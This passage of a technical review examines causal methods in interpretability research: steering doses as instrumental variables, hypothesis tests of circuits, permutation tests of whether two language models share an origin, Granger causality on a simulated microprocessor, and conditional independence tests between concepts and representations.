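If the dose raises the feature by 2 and a logit by 1, the ratio estimator gives an effect of 0.5 per unit of the feature. But every later layer reads the whole residual stream, and $v$ may carry more than this feature. If 0.4 of the change in the logit bypasses the feature, only 0.6 runs through it, and the true effect is $0.6/2 = 0.3$. More texts won't correct this error, and the first-stage F will still be high. The researcher can measure the dose's effect on the logit exactly for a given set of texts by running each one with and without the dose, but how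 much of that effect runs through the feature remains uncertain.

Economists have the same problem with weather, which is effectively random but affects people in many ways. The online notebook *Instrumental Variables* recommends a paper by Jonathan Mellon that, according to its title, identifies 176 potential exclusion violations in studies that use weather as an instrument.

If the researcher knows where the bypass runs, a second steering vector can solve the problem. Suppose dose A raises features 1 and 2 by 2 and 1, and the logit by 1. Dose B raises them by 1 and 2, and the logit by 1.1. Then

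$$2\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 1, \qquad \beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 1.1,$$

which gives $\beta_1 = 0.3$ and $\beta_2 = 0.4$. The missing 0.4 ran through feature 2. This method needs at least as many independent doses as there are routes to the logit, and a residual stream with thousands of dimensions could have a great many.

There is plenty of evidence that steering disturbs more than its target. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 SAE features one at a time in each of four language models and counted how many features in a later layer changed. Steering often disturbed unrelated features, and the direction of its effect on the output could vary between texts. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) likewise found more off-target than on-target changes in generated reports.

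Neither study measures violations of exclusion directly, because some of the later changes could be effects of the target feature itself, and so part of the effect the researcher wants to estimate. Duan's results may still help in choosing instruments. Statistics calculated before steering, such as how much other features crowd a feature's direction, partly predicted which features would steer cleanly. In GPT-2-small, the features predicted to be clean were more consistent and caused fewer side effects on new texts, but in the other three models the benefit was less complete.

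### A steering experiment with measured doses

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, report the numbers needed to apply the ratio to a real model. They gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. Their steering vector was the difference between the model's average activations on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions. Across 500 other questions, abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

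Kumaran and colleagues found that each unit of steering raised their measure of confidence by 0.11 and lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 0.82. Using the steering dose as an instrument would give an effect of $-0.82/0.11 \approx -7.5$ per unit of confidence. They instead fitted a mediation model, which divides the total effect among several routes, and obtained $-5.15$. They attributed 67% of the total effect to confidence and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. If their mediation model is right, the instrumental-variable estimate is about 45% too large in magnitude.

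But the experiment randomised neither confidence nor the decision rule, so the estimate of $-5.15$ is valid only if confidence and abstention have no hidden common causes. The measure of confidence is also very close to the outcome. It tracks the gap between the most probable answer and the abstention option. Because the model always picked the most probable option, it abstained exactly when this gap was negative. The steering vector clearly changes abstention, but the mediation model provides much weaker evidence that an internal confidence feature mediates the effect.

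A null result is also ambiguous. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied whether models use their own checks of a suggested answer. In Llama, they could decode the result of the check from the activations, but steering along that direction left the decision effectively unchanged. In Gemma, steering along the corresponding direction did change decisions. They note that steering stands in for the model's verification evidence only if the direction represents that evidence. Steering in Llama could therefore have missed the relevant variable, in which case the relevance condition would fail and the null result would not be evidence that the effect is zero.

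### Effects that differ between texts

When effects vary, an instrumental estimate is an average effect over the cases whose treatment the instrument changes. Economists call this a local average treatment effect, and *Constructing an Instrument as a Function of Covariates* (2025) notes that this is the common interpretation. The average makes sense only if the instrument changes the treatment in the same direction in all of those cases.

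Steering does not always move a feature in the same direction on every text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) discusses "anti-steerable" inputs, where steering moves the behaviour in the opposite direction. Suppose a dose raises the feature by 3 on half the texts, where each unit adds 0.2 to the logit. On the other half, it lowers the feature by 1, and each unit adds 0.6. The logit then rises by 0.6 on the first half and falls by 0.6 on the second. The ratio of the average logit change to the average feature change is zero, even though the feature has a positive effect on every text.

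A large dose can also take the model outside its normal range. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares steering vectors with the change in activation that the model produces when it performs a task. The vectors that worked were 77 times as large as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. When scaled down to natural size, they had very little effect. These results come from one task in each model, chosen because steering had a strong effect there. Even so, a per-unit effect estimated from such doses may not apply to the variation in ordinary text.

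### Many steering vectors have similar effects

The choice of steering vector matters because different vectors can change behaviour in nearly the same way. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from a linear approximation. If $J$ is the matrix of the logits' responses to small changes in each activation, adding $\alpha v$ changes the logits by about $\alpha J v$. For any vector $v_0$ with $J v_0 = 0$,

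$$J(v + v_0) = Jv,$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect on the output. If one such $v_0$ exists, so do infinitely many equivalent steering vectors.

This can make the ratio estimator meaningless. Suppose $v$ raises a feature by 2 and the logit by 1. If $v_0$ raises the same feature by another 2 without affecting the output, then $v + v_0$ gives a ratio of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Both doses are random and both move the feature strongly, so the different ratios mean that exclusion must fail for at least one. Comparing several vectors therefore works as an overidentification test, which can reveal a problem but can't prove that any vector is valid, even if they all agree.

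Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They added random vectors orthogonal to the steering vector and scored the generated text with classifiers. The difference in scores averaged about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference. Steering vectors found by two different methods had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, but the scores never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations.

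The experiments support a weaker conclusion than the proof. In Qwen, steering for formality moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector moved them by another 40.9. Unlike a $v_0$ from the proof, the added vectors had a large effect on the output, and only the classifier scores stayed similar. A small difference in scores could also mean that neither vector changed the trait much. In a separate test with several kinds of prompts, the difference reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy classifiers. They did not check that the directions they counted as inert are the ones that $J$ sends to zero. The results still show that a change in behaviour is poor evidence that a particular direction represents a concept.

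### Existing studies of trained models

No published study appears to use an instrumental variable to estimate the effect of one activation on another, or on the output, in a trained language model. OrthoFormer is a new architecture tested on synthetic sequences. The steering experiments randomise or vary a dose, but they report its total effect or a mediation analysis, not an instrumental estimate.

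The closest precedents come from image recognition. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (2021) used instrumental variables to make classifiers more robust to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes. *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (2023) applied instrumental regression to the intermediate features of image classifiers. A survey, *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023), describes several methods that use random or adversarial changes to an input or its features as the instrument. Like a steering dose, such changes violate the exclusion condition if they affect the output through routes the chosen features do not capture.

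Other work on language models borrows related methods from econometrics. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) moved activations along a direction thought to represent truth, then used a difference-in-differences design to measure how much more this changed the probability of correct tokens than of random ones. Subtracting the change in random tokens removes side effects common to both, but not those that favour correct tokens for some other reason. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) used SAE steering to generate texts that differ in a chosen feature, in order to estimate the effects of the text itself. Simple estimates were significantly biased because the texts also differed in other ways, so the researchers adjusted for those differences.

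Interpretability papers seldom discuss such assumptions separately. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. A larger audit of 30 papers also found none, but its coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so the full papers may have contained such sections. Lin and Liu cite instrumental variables as part of the econometric tradition they admire, but they recommend only that researchers state their assumptions. When a steering dose is the instrument, the assumption to state is exclusion. Researchers can partly test it by ablating or patching the feature and measuring how much of the dose's effect disappears.

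## Independence tests on models where the answer is known

Researchers can find out how often a test goes wrong by running it on a system whose structure they already know. Such systems include transformers with a known algorithm compiled into their weights, models with documented fine-tuning histories, and an old computer chip with a complete wiring diagram. Researchers have tried independence tests, or closely related methods, on all three.

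### Removing a circuit and testing what remains

Many interpretability papers claim that a small circuit performs some task. If the circuit does all the work, then removing it should leave a network whose success on an input is unrelated to the full model's success. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turn this idea into a test. Let $M$ be the full model, $\bar C$ the model without circuit $C$, and $s$ a score for how well an output answers the task. For a random input $X$ with correct answer $Y$, the null hypothesis is

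$$s(\bar C(X), Y) \perp s(M(X), Y).$$

The test measures dependence with HSIC and gets a p-value by shuffling one list of scores against the other. A researcher who believes the circuit is correct hopes the test will not reject independence.

The remaining components still need the inputs that the removed ones provided, so the researcher has to supply substitutes. Zero ablation supplies zeros. Symmetric token replacement runs the model on a slightly altered text and supplies the activations from that run. For example, if the original text is about a war that began in 1973, the altered text changes the year to 1901.

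Shi and colleagues tested six circuits:

- Two are compiled circuits. One reverses a short sequence, and the other computes the proportion of tokens that are an x. They come from the compiler that *Tracr* (2023) introduced, which translates programs into transformer weights, so its users know the right circuit in advance.
- The induction circuit continues repeated sequences, such as completing "Durs" with "ley" if "Dursley" appeared earlier. The score is the log probability of the correct token.
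- The indirect-object circuit completes "John gave an apple to" with "Mary" if the text has mentioned both people. The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
- The greater-than circuit completes the year in which an event ended. The score is the probability of endings later than the starting year minus the probability of the other endings.
- The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The score compares the logit of the correct name with that of the strongest wrong one.

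They used zero ablation for the induction circuit and symmetric token replacement for the other three circuits found in trained models.

| Circuit | Model | HSIC | p-value | Independence | Inputs on which the circuit beats the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Compiled | 0.000 | 1.000 | Pass | Same scores |
| Proportion | Compiled | 0.000 | 1.000 | Pass | Same scores |
| Induction | 2 layers, attention only | 0.001 | 0.669 | Pass | 3% |
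| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.001 | 0.01 | Fail | 24% |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.000 | 0.000 | Fail | 7% |
| Docstring | 4 layers, attention only | 0.001 | 0.01 | Fail | 10% |

The caption of the original results table reverses the meaning of the tick marks. It states that a tick means the test rejected the null hypothesis, but the induction circuit has a tick for independence with a p-value of 0.669, far above the 5% threshold for rejection. The appendix confirms that not rejecting the null counts as passing. A tick therefore means "not rejected" for the independence, equivalence and minimality tests in that table.

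The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other. With the tolerance Shi and colleagues chose, the circuit should outperform the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs. None of the four circuits from trained models comes close to that range. The compiled circuits match their models exactly, so the test can't be applied to them, and Shi and colleagues count them as passing.

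The minimality test checks a circuit for unnecessary connections. It adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new connections and records how much the score changes. Repeating this 1,000 or 10,000 times gives a range of score changes for irrelevant connections. Removing any of the circuit's original connections should change the score more than most of these removals did. The compiled and induction circuits pass. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits fail, and Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the connections in the first and about 50% in the second with little loss of fidelity. The paper is inconsistent about the docstring circuit. The main text describes it as minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its connections differ significantly from irrelevant ones.

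A circuit can fail these tests and still matter more than a random one. In a looser test, removing any of the four circuits did significantly more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model.

### Why the compiled circuits are a weak check

The compiled circuits are the only ones in the study with a known structure, and Shi and colleagues take the results on them as support for the tests. I would not give those results much weight as support for the independence test.

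because the full model's score probably never varies. The score for these tasks is the distance between the model's output and the correct output. A compiled program that always gives the right answer has a distance of zero on every input, and a constant is independent of everything. The test would then pass any circuit at all, including an empty one.

The reported numbers fit this explanation. If both scores varied and were independent, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and two values of 1.000 would be a rare coincidence. With a constant score, every shuffle gives an HSIC of exactly zero, and the p-value is 1 if ties count towards it. (The algorithm as printed counts only shuffles with a strictly larger HSIC, which would give a p-value of 0, so the code presumably differs from it.)

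A better check would remove only part of a known circuit and see whether the test rejects. That requires a model that performs its task imperfectly, so its score varies. A model that resembles an ordinary one would also help. *InterpBench* (2024) notes that most weights and activations in Tracr models are zero and that none of their features are in superposition. It provides transformers trained to implement a known circuit, with weights and activations closer to those of naturally trained models.

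### How a good circuit can fail and a bad one can pass

The greater-than circuit has the smallest p-value of the six, but this need not mean that the rest of GPT-2 small can compare years. Suppose that removing the circuit leaves a network that ignores the starting year and gives all hundred two-digit endings the same probability. For a starting year ending in $y$, there are $99-y$ valid endings and $y+1$ invalid ones, so the score is

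$$\frac{(99-y)-(y+1)}{100} = \frac{98-2y}{100}.$$

The remaining network's score is 0.78 for a war that began in 1710 and −0.82 for one that began in 1790. This score is an exact function of the starting year, even though the remaining network has no information about that year. If the full model is even slightly less accurate late in the century, when few valid endings remain, its score and the remaining network's score are dependent, and a perfect circuit fails the independence test. Symmetric token replacement makes this kind of dependence more likely because it gives the removed components a starting year of 01, after which almost any ending is valid.

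The other tasks have similar problems. A model may favour common names regardless of the sentence, which would affect the indirect-object score with or without the circuit. Common tokens are also easier to predict than rare ones, which would affect the induction score.

One remedy is to test whether the scores are independent given whatever makes an input easy or hard. For the greater-than task, this only requires shuffling scores among texts with the same starting year. For the indirect-object task, a researcher could shuffle scores among sentences with the same pair of names. Shi and colleagues did neither, so their rejections of independence show that the scores are related but not why.

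A pass is just as hard to interpret, because it means only that the test found no significant dependence. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their test misses a real dependence. Their induction dataset has 40 sequences of 300 tokens. If each sequence counts as one observation, as the notation in their algorithm suggests, the sample is so small that even an ordinary correlation test would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about half the time.

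Sample size may also explain why the induction circuit passed when others failed. Its HSIC matches that of the indirect-object and docstring circuits to three decimal places, but its p-value is 0.669 and theirs are 0.01. The HSIC of shuffled data shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so a value of 0.001 can be unremarkable in a small sample and significant in a larger one. The kernel bandwidth and the spread of the scores also affect the result, but the paper doesn't report them or the dataset sizes for the other tasks. Even if sample size doesn't explain this result, circuits are more likely to pass this kind of test when researchers examine them on little data.

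An unnecessary circuit can also pass the independence test. If the rest of the network contained a backup that solved the task perfectly, the network's score without the circuit would be constant, and the test would pass. The test therefore needs to be read alongside a measure of how much performance drops when the circuit is removed.

Finally, the result depends on how the researcher removes the circuit. The induction circuit is the only one of the four that Shi and colleagues tested with zero ablation, and the only one that passed. With symmetric token replacement, the removed components still carry information from the altered text, including the event and the century in the greater-than task, and this information can influence both scores. In another test, on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, replacing the entire model's activations this way unexpectedly did less damage than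 replacing only the circuit's. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

### Testing whether two models share an origin

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models started from independent random initialisations. Two models with different random starting weights are independent even if they trained on the same data, but a fine-tuned copy is not independent of the original. Shi and colleagues hold the weights fixed and treat the inputs as random, whereas Zhu and colleagues treat the initial weights as random, which gives them a test with an exact guarantee.

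The guarantee comes from a symmetry. Each MLP in a Llama model computes

$$D\bigl(\sigma(Gx)\odot(Ux)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and each hidden unit has one row in $G$, one row in $U$ and one column in $D$. Reordering the units changes nothing in the output as long as all three parts of each unit move together. Random initialisation treats all the units alike, and so do standard training algorithms such as Adam. Training could therefore just as easily have produced the same units in any other order. If two models are independent, unit 57 in one has no more reason to resemble unit 57 in the other than to resemble unit 3,000. Fine-tuning, by contrast, usually leaves the units in their original order.

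To get a p-value, one can randomly reorder the first model's units 99 times and measure the distance between the two models' weights each time. If the real order gives a smaller distance than all 99 random ones, the p-value is 0.01. Under independence, the real order's distance is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the test's false positive rate exactly matches the chosen significance level. This holds for any measure of similarity and any training data, without assumptions about how activations are distributed. Only one of the two models has to satisfy the assumptions about training.

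The symmetry fails if the training algorithm treats units differently according to their position, for example by giving each its own learning rate. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also breaks the symmetry if we treat the pattern of switched-off units as fixed. Zhu and colleagues extend the theorem to dropout by treating the pattern as random.

With only 99 reorderings, the p-value can't fall below 0.01. A faster version of the test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, based on either their weights or their activations, and computes the rank correlation between the paired units' positions. Suppose an MLP has 10,000 units and fine-tuning has scrambled the pairing for all but 5% of them. The correlation is then about 0.05, which gives

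$$t = 0.05\sqrt{\frac{9{,}998}{1-0.05^2}} \approx 5$$

and a p-value of about 3 in 10 million. Because the units in each layer can be reordered separately, the layers give independent p-values, which the test combines into one.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture and documented origins. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 share an origin and 141 do not. Both fast versions gave p-values below $10^{-307}$ for all 69 related pairs, including pairs with Llemma, a version of Llama 2 trained on a further 750 billion tokens. For the unrelated pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for independent models. Comparing the models' outputs worked much less well. CodeLlama's predictions differed more from Llama 2's than the original Llama's did, although CodeLlama is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 and the original Llama is unrelated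 to it by this definition.

Zhu and colleagues also trained two OLMo-architecture models on the same data, changing only the initial weights and the data order. Only one of the 16 p-values from four tests at four checkpoints was below 0.05. The two models probably respond to many of the same features of a text, so this result is good evidence that the tests detect a shared origin and not merely similar learning. The result also means that the tests can't show whether two activations in one model are independent across texts.

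### A version that withstands disguise

Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could shuffle its hidden units after fine-tuning. The model would behave exactly as before, but the tests above would no longer detect its origin. Zhu and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a more complex transformation that rotates the weight matrices without changing the output. When they compared Llama 2 with a copy transformed this way, the two fast tests gave p-values of 0.517 and 0.323.

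Each hidden unit multiplies two numbers, one from $G$ and one from $U$, and their robust test uses this structure. It pairs the units of the two models by their $G$ activations, pairs them again by their $U$ activations, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling the units changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree if the models are related. For unrelated models, the two pairings should have little in common.

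This version has no exact guarantee, because it relies on a conjecture about which changes to the weights preserve the output. Its values on the 141 unrelated pairs were still close to uniformly distributed, and it detected all 69 related pairs and the disguised copies. It also worked against a stronger attack, in which Zhu and colleagues replaced each of a model's 32 MLPs in turn with a wider one trained from scratch to imitate it. The weakest result, from a layer where the imitation was poor, was about $10^{-26}$.

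The robust test can also compare individual layers of models of different sizes. Meta had reported that it made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The test matched all 28 layers of the smaller model to layers of the larger one, leaving layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model unmatched. For Llama 3.2-1B, it found matches for 13 of the 16 layers.

### Granger causality on a microprocessor

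Long before researchers looked for circuits in language models, neuroscientists were inferring connections from recordings of brain activity. One of their standard tools is Granger causality. A series $X$ Granger-causes a series $Y$ if the past of $X$ helps to predict $Y$ better than the past of $Y$ does alone. A common measure is

$$F_{X\to Y} = \ln\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{error using the past of } Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{error using the past of } X \text{ and } Y)},$$

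which is zero if $X$ adds nothing. The conditional form includes the past of other recorded series in both predictions. It is in effect a conditional independence test that uses the order of events to decide which way an arrow points.

Deterministic systems cause trouble here too. Suppose a clock wire alternates between 0 and 1 and a second wire copies it one step later. The second wire's own past already predicts it perfectly, so the clock's past can't improve the prediction, and the method misses a real cause. Hidden common causes can produce false positives. If an unrecorded signal reaches $X$ one step before it reaches $Y$, $X$ helps predict $Y$ without affecting it.

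Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried Granger causality and other methods from neuroscience on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. The chip has 3,510 transistors, is deterministic and is understood at every level. They recorded the simulation while it started up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. To imitate brain recordings, they averaged the switching of transistors within each of five regions of the chip. They then ran a conditional Granger analysis on 100 one-millisecond recordings per game, using the previous 20 time steps for prediction.

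The analysis correctly found that the decoders, which interpret instructions, affect the status bits, and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But for Donkey Kong it wrongly found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Jonas and Kording call the link from Granger causality to causal interaction "tentative at best". They give no overall error rate, and five regions are too few to estimate one.

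Interventions did not automatically lead to understanding either. When Jonas and Kording forced single transistors to stay on, 1,560 of them stopped all three games from starting, and 186 stopped only one. These 186 transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game, so it would be misleading to call one that stopped only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor".

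Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, measured performance on the same chip more precisely. They disturbed each distinct transistor in turn and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle. In one period, about 300 of 36,000 pairs were causal. They then ranked pairs by how strongly each method, using only undisturbed recordings, suggested a causal link.

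| Method, tested on Donkey Kong | Chance of ranking a causal pair above a non-causal one | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Granger causality | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Neural network trained on known causal pairs | 0.97 | 0.48 |

Precision is the share of pairs above a given point in the ranking that are causal. Granger causality did far better than a random ranking, whose average precision would be about 0.008 if 300 in 36,000 pairs were causal. But it did no better than correlation, which doesn't distinguish cause from effect. Granger causality's first score, 0.81, looks good only because non-causal pairs are so common that a method can rank most of them low and still fill the top of its list with false links. Such a score would be misleading in the same way in a search for links among thousands of activations.

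The disturbances also showed that a wiring diagram does not determine which connections matter at a given moment. Disturbing one transistor changed no others, despite its physical connections. Disturbing another affected many transistors at one point in a game and hardly any at a different point. Redundancy can also hide connections. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) discusses a study in which Granger causality failed because of the mechanisms that keep a neural circuit working despite disturbances.

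The neural network in the table did much better because Wang and Kording trained it on pairs whose causal relation they had already established by intervention. It also worked on transistors it had not seen in training and on the other two games, where its average precision was 0.44 and 0.49. Researchers could train a similar method for language models, since they can intervene on activations as often as their computing resources allow, but they would have to check that what it learned from one model or set of texts also held for others.

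## Tests of conditional independence between concepts and representations in trained models

For an ordinary trained model, researchers have no known mechanism to check their results against, such as a compiled circuit or a chip's wiring diagram. They can still test whether a representation or prediction depends on a concept when they hold other information fixed. The result depends heavily on what they hold fixed. Fixing the whole input would leave no dependence to find, so the methods below fix something smaller, such as the current word, a short list of other concepts or an embedding of a text.

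### Conditional probing

Researchers who train a probe to predict a word's part of speech from a layer's activations usually compare it with a probe trained on a baseline, such as the word's embedding before the model has processed any context. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out a flaw in this comparison. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so the baseline does well. A representation that encoded only what the word alone doesn't determine, such as whether "run" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, would score worse than the baseline, even though it contains exactly the information that context adds.

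They instead train one probe on the baseline $B$ together with the representation $R$, train another on $B$ with zeros in place of $R$, and subtract. If the score is the probe's average log loss, the difference estimates

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B, R),$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest average loss, in bits, that any probe in the family $\mathcal V$ can achieve when predicting the label $Y$.

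In ELMo, a language model with two contextual layers, the usual comparison showed that the first layer had 0.20 bits more information about part of speech than the baseline, and the second layer had 0.16 bits more. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline therefore came from the second layer losing information about the word itself. In RoBERTa, which has twelve contextual layers, part-of-speech information missing from the word embedding remained usable in deeper layers than the usual comparison suggested. Conditioning did not change the trend for sentiment or named entities.

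The restriction to a family of probes matters because each layer's activations are a function of the layer's input. By the data processing inequality, they can't carry more information about a label than that input does, in the ordinary mathematical sense of information. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of an encrypted document, which carries as much information about its topic as the plain text does, although nobody without the key can use it. With a simple family, such as linear probes, measured information can increase when the network's computation makes a property easier to read.

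For the same reason, conditional probing does not test conditional independence. Suppose the baseline is two independent fair bits, the label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and the representation is a copy of the label. The baseline determines both the label and the representation, so they are independent given the baseline. But a linear probe can't compute the label from the two bits, and its loss is 1 bit. Adding the representation reduces the loss to zero, so conditional probing gives a value of 1 bit.

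Conditional probing can also miss a real dependence. Suppose the baseline and the representation are independent fair bits, and the label is 1 when they differ. Together they determine the label, but a linear probe gains nothing from adding the representation to the baseline, so the measure is 0 bits. Hewitt and colleagues prove that their measure is zero when the representation is independent of the label and baseline jointly, which is a stronger condition than conditional independence. The method also has no null distribution, so a difference of 0.02 bits has no p-value.

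### Testing importance by betting

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, developed tests with a controlled error rate for image classifiers. The classifiers use vision-language models, which place images and text in a shared space. An encoder turns an image into a vector $H$, and a classifier $g$ turns $H$ into a score $\hat Y = g(H)$ for a class such as "dog". The model's text encoder supplies a vector $c_j$ for each concept, such as "tail", and $Z_j = c_j \cdot H$ measures how much of the concept the image contains. They define three null hypotheses:

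- Under the global null, $\hat Y \perp Z_j$ across all images.
- Under the global conditional null, $\hat Y \perp Z_j \mid Z_{-j}$, where $Z_{-j}$ contains the other concepts on the researcher's list. "Stick" may predict the dog score by itself but add nothing to "tail" and "paws".
- The local null concerns a single image. The researcher fixes a few of its concept values, draws vectors $H$ that match them and records the scores. Under the null, fixing concept $j$ as well does not change the distribution of scores.

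Each test is a betting game against the null. The bettor starts with wealth $K_0 = 1$ and stakes a fraction $v_t$ of it in round $t$:

$$K_t = K_{t-1}(1 + v_t \kappa_t),$$

where the payoff $\kappa_t$ lies between −1 and 1. The test rejects the null as soon as wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% test.

In the conditional test, each round compares a real triple $(\hat Y, Z_j, Z_{-j})$ with a synthetic one, which replaces $Z_j$ with a random draw from its distribution given $Z_{-j}$, made without using $\hat Y$. A kernel function fitted to earlier rounds scores how closely each triple resembles a real one, and the payoff is the hyperbolic tangent of the difference between the two scores. If the null is true, the real and synthetic triples have the same distribution, so a gain is as likely as a loss of the same size. No strategy can then make expected wealth exceed 1, and the probability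 that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

Suppose a bettor starts with wealth 1 and wins or loses 20% of current wealth each round. If the null is true, the bettor wins half the rounds. Average wealth stays at 1, but a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.96, so most bettors slowly lose their money. If the null is false and the bettor wins 70% of rounds, wealth grows by about 6% a round and reaches 20 after about 50 rounds. With 60% wins, it takes about 150. Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by importance using this waiting time, although they do not prove how long their tests should take.

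Testing many concepts requires a stricter threshold. For 20 concepts at the 5% level, the first rejection needs a wealth of 400, the second 200 and the third 133. These thresholds keep the expected share of false discoveries at or below 5%.

### Error rates and the sampler

The conditional test's reliability depends on how closely its generated samples match the true conditional distribution. Teneggi and Sulam first ran the test on simulated data for which they knew that distribution exactly, and on a neural network that counted coloured digits in synthetic images. They repeated each test 100 times. With a Gaussian kernel, the tests kept false rejections at the nominal 5% level and detected real dependence. With a linear kernel, the conditional test almost never rejected, however strong the dependence. With only 100 images, the conditional test ranked an irrelevant digit above a relevant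 one.

They then tested eight vision-language models on photographs: three versions of CLIP, two of OpenCLIP, and FLAVA, ALIGN and BLIP. Nobody knows the conditional distribution of concepts in photographs, so they approximated it. To replace an image's value for "tail", their sampler picks another image, favouring those with similar values for the other concepts, and adds a little noise to that image's "tail" value. They widened the neighbourhood of similar images until it effectively contained 2,000, which is about a fifth of the 9,469 training images in Imagenette, one of their data sets.

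With a neighbourhood this wide, the replacement values only partly reflect the other concepts. A bettor may then recognise a counterfeit because its "tail" value doesn't fit its "paws" value, even if the prediction doesn't depend on tails. The 5% guarantee doesn't apply here, and the experiments on photographs could not measure the false rejection rate.

They compared the results with human annotations. For each of ten animal species, they ranked 20 attributes, ten present in the species and ten absent, and counted the top ten as important. The global test scored 0.65 on the F1 measure (where 1 is perfect), the conditional test 0.57, and an older method that trains an interpretable linear classifier 0.53. A random ranking would average 0.5, which makes these scores less impressive. An absent attribute can also matter to a classifier, as the lack of stripes might when it identifies a lion.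 The local test scored up to 0.93 on photographs of birds, but there the concept values came from human annotators rather than the model's own vectors.

### Using the betting tests on hidden states

To use these tests on a language model, a researcher could let $H$ be the residual stream at the last token and $\hat Y$ the logit of a particular next token. An ordinary language model has no separate text encoder to supply concept vectors in that space, so the researcher would have to find them from labelled texts or with an SAE. The researcher would also need independent texts and would use one token position from each.

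Testing SAE features would require a new sampler, because most of their values are zero and adding noise to a zero would produce a value that is easy to tell from a real one. Testing rare features would also require far more data. Teneggi and Sulam used at most 800 samples in their conditional tests on photographs, and a feature that fires on one text in a thousand would probably fire once or not at all in a sample of that size.

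The list of concepts also has to be short. If the other concepts span the whole activation space, conditioning on them amounts to conditioning on all of $H$, which makes the conditional null trivially true. Teneggi and Sulam avoid this problem by testing about 20 concepts in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

The local test also needs the model's output for substituted vectors. This output is easy to compute after the last layer, where the next-token logits depend only on the vector at the last position. At earlier layers, the output also depends on the other positions through attention, so the researcher would have to insert each substitute into a run of the model, which is already an intervention.

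### Conditioning on a text through its embedding

Some tests condition on a whole text. In *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text*, Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model's summary $X$ of a speech $Z$ reveals anything about the speaker's gender or party group $Y$ beyond what the speech reveals. The null hypothesis is $X \perp Y \mid Z$.

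A model with fixed weights computes the summary from the speech and perhaps some random numbers, so given the full speech, the summary is independent of everything about the speaker. This null can fail only if the weights are also treated as random. The weights may then carry information about the speaker into the summary if the training data included the same speech with its speaker's name.

Simnacher and colleagues illustrate this kind of memorisation with a predictor that averages the labels of the $k$ most similar training points. On new data, its predictions are independent of the labels given the inputs. On the training data, each point is its own nearest neighbour, so its label is included in the average. Their test detected the resulting dependence more often for smaller $k$, where each label has more weight.

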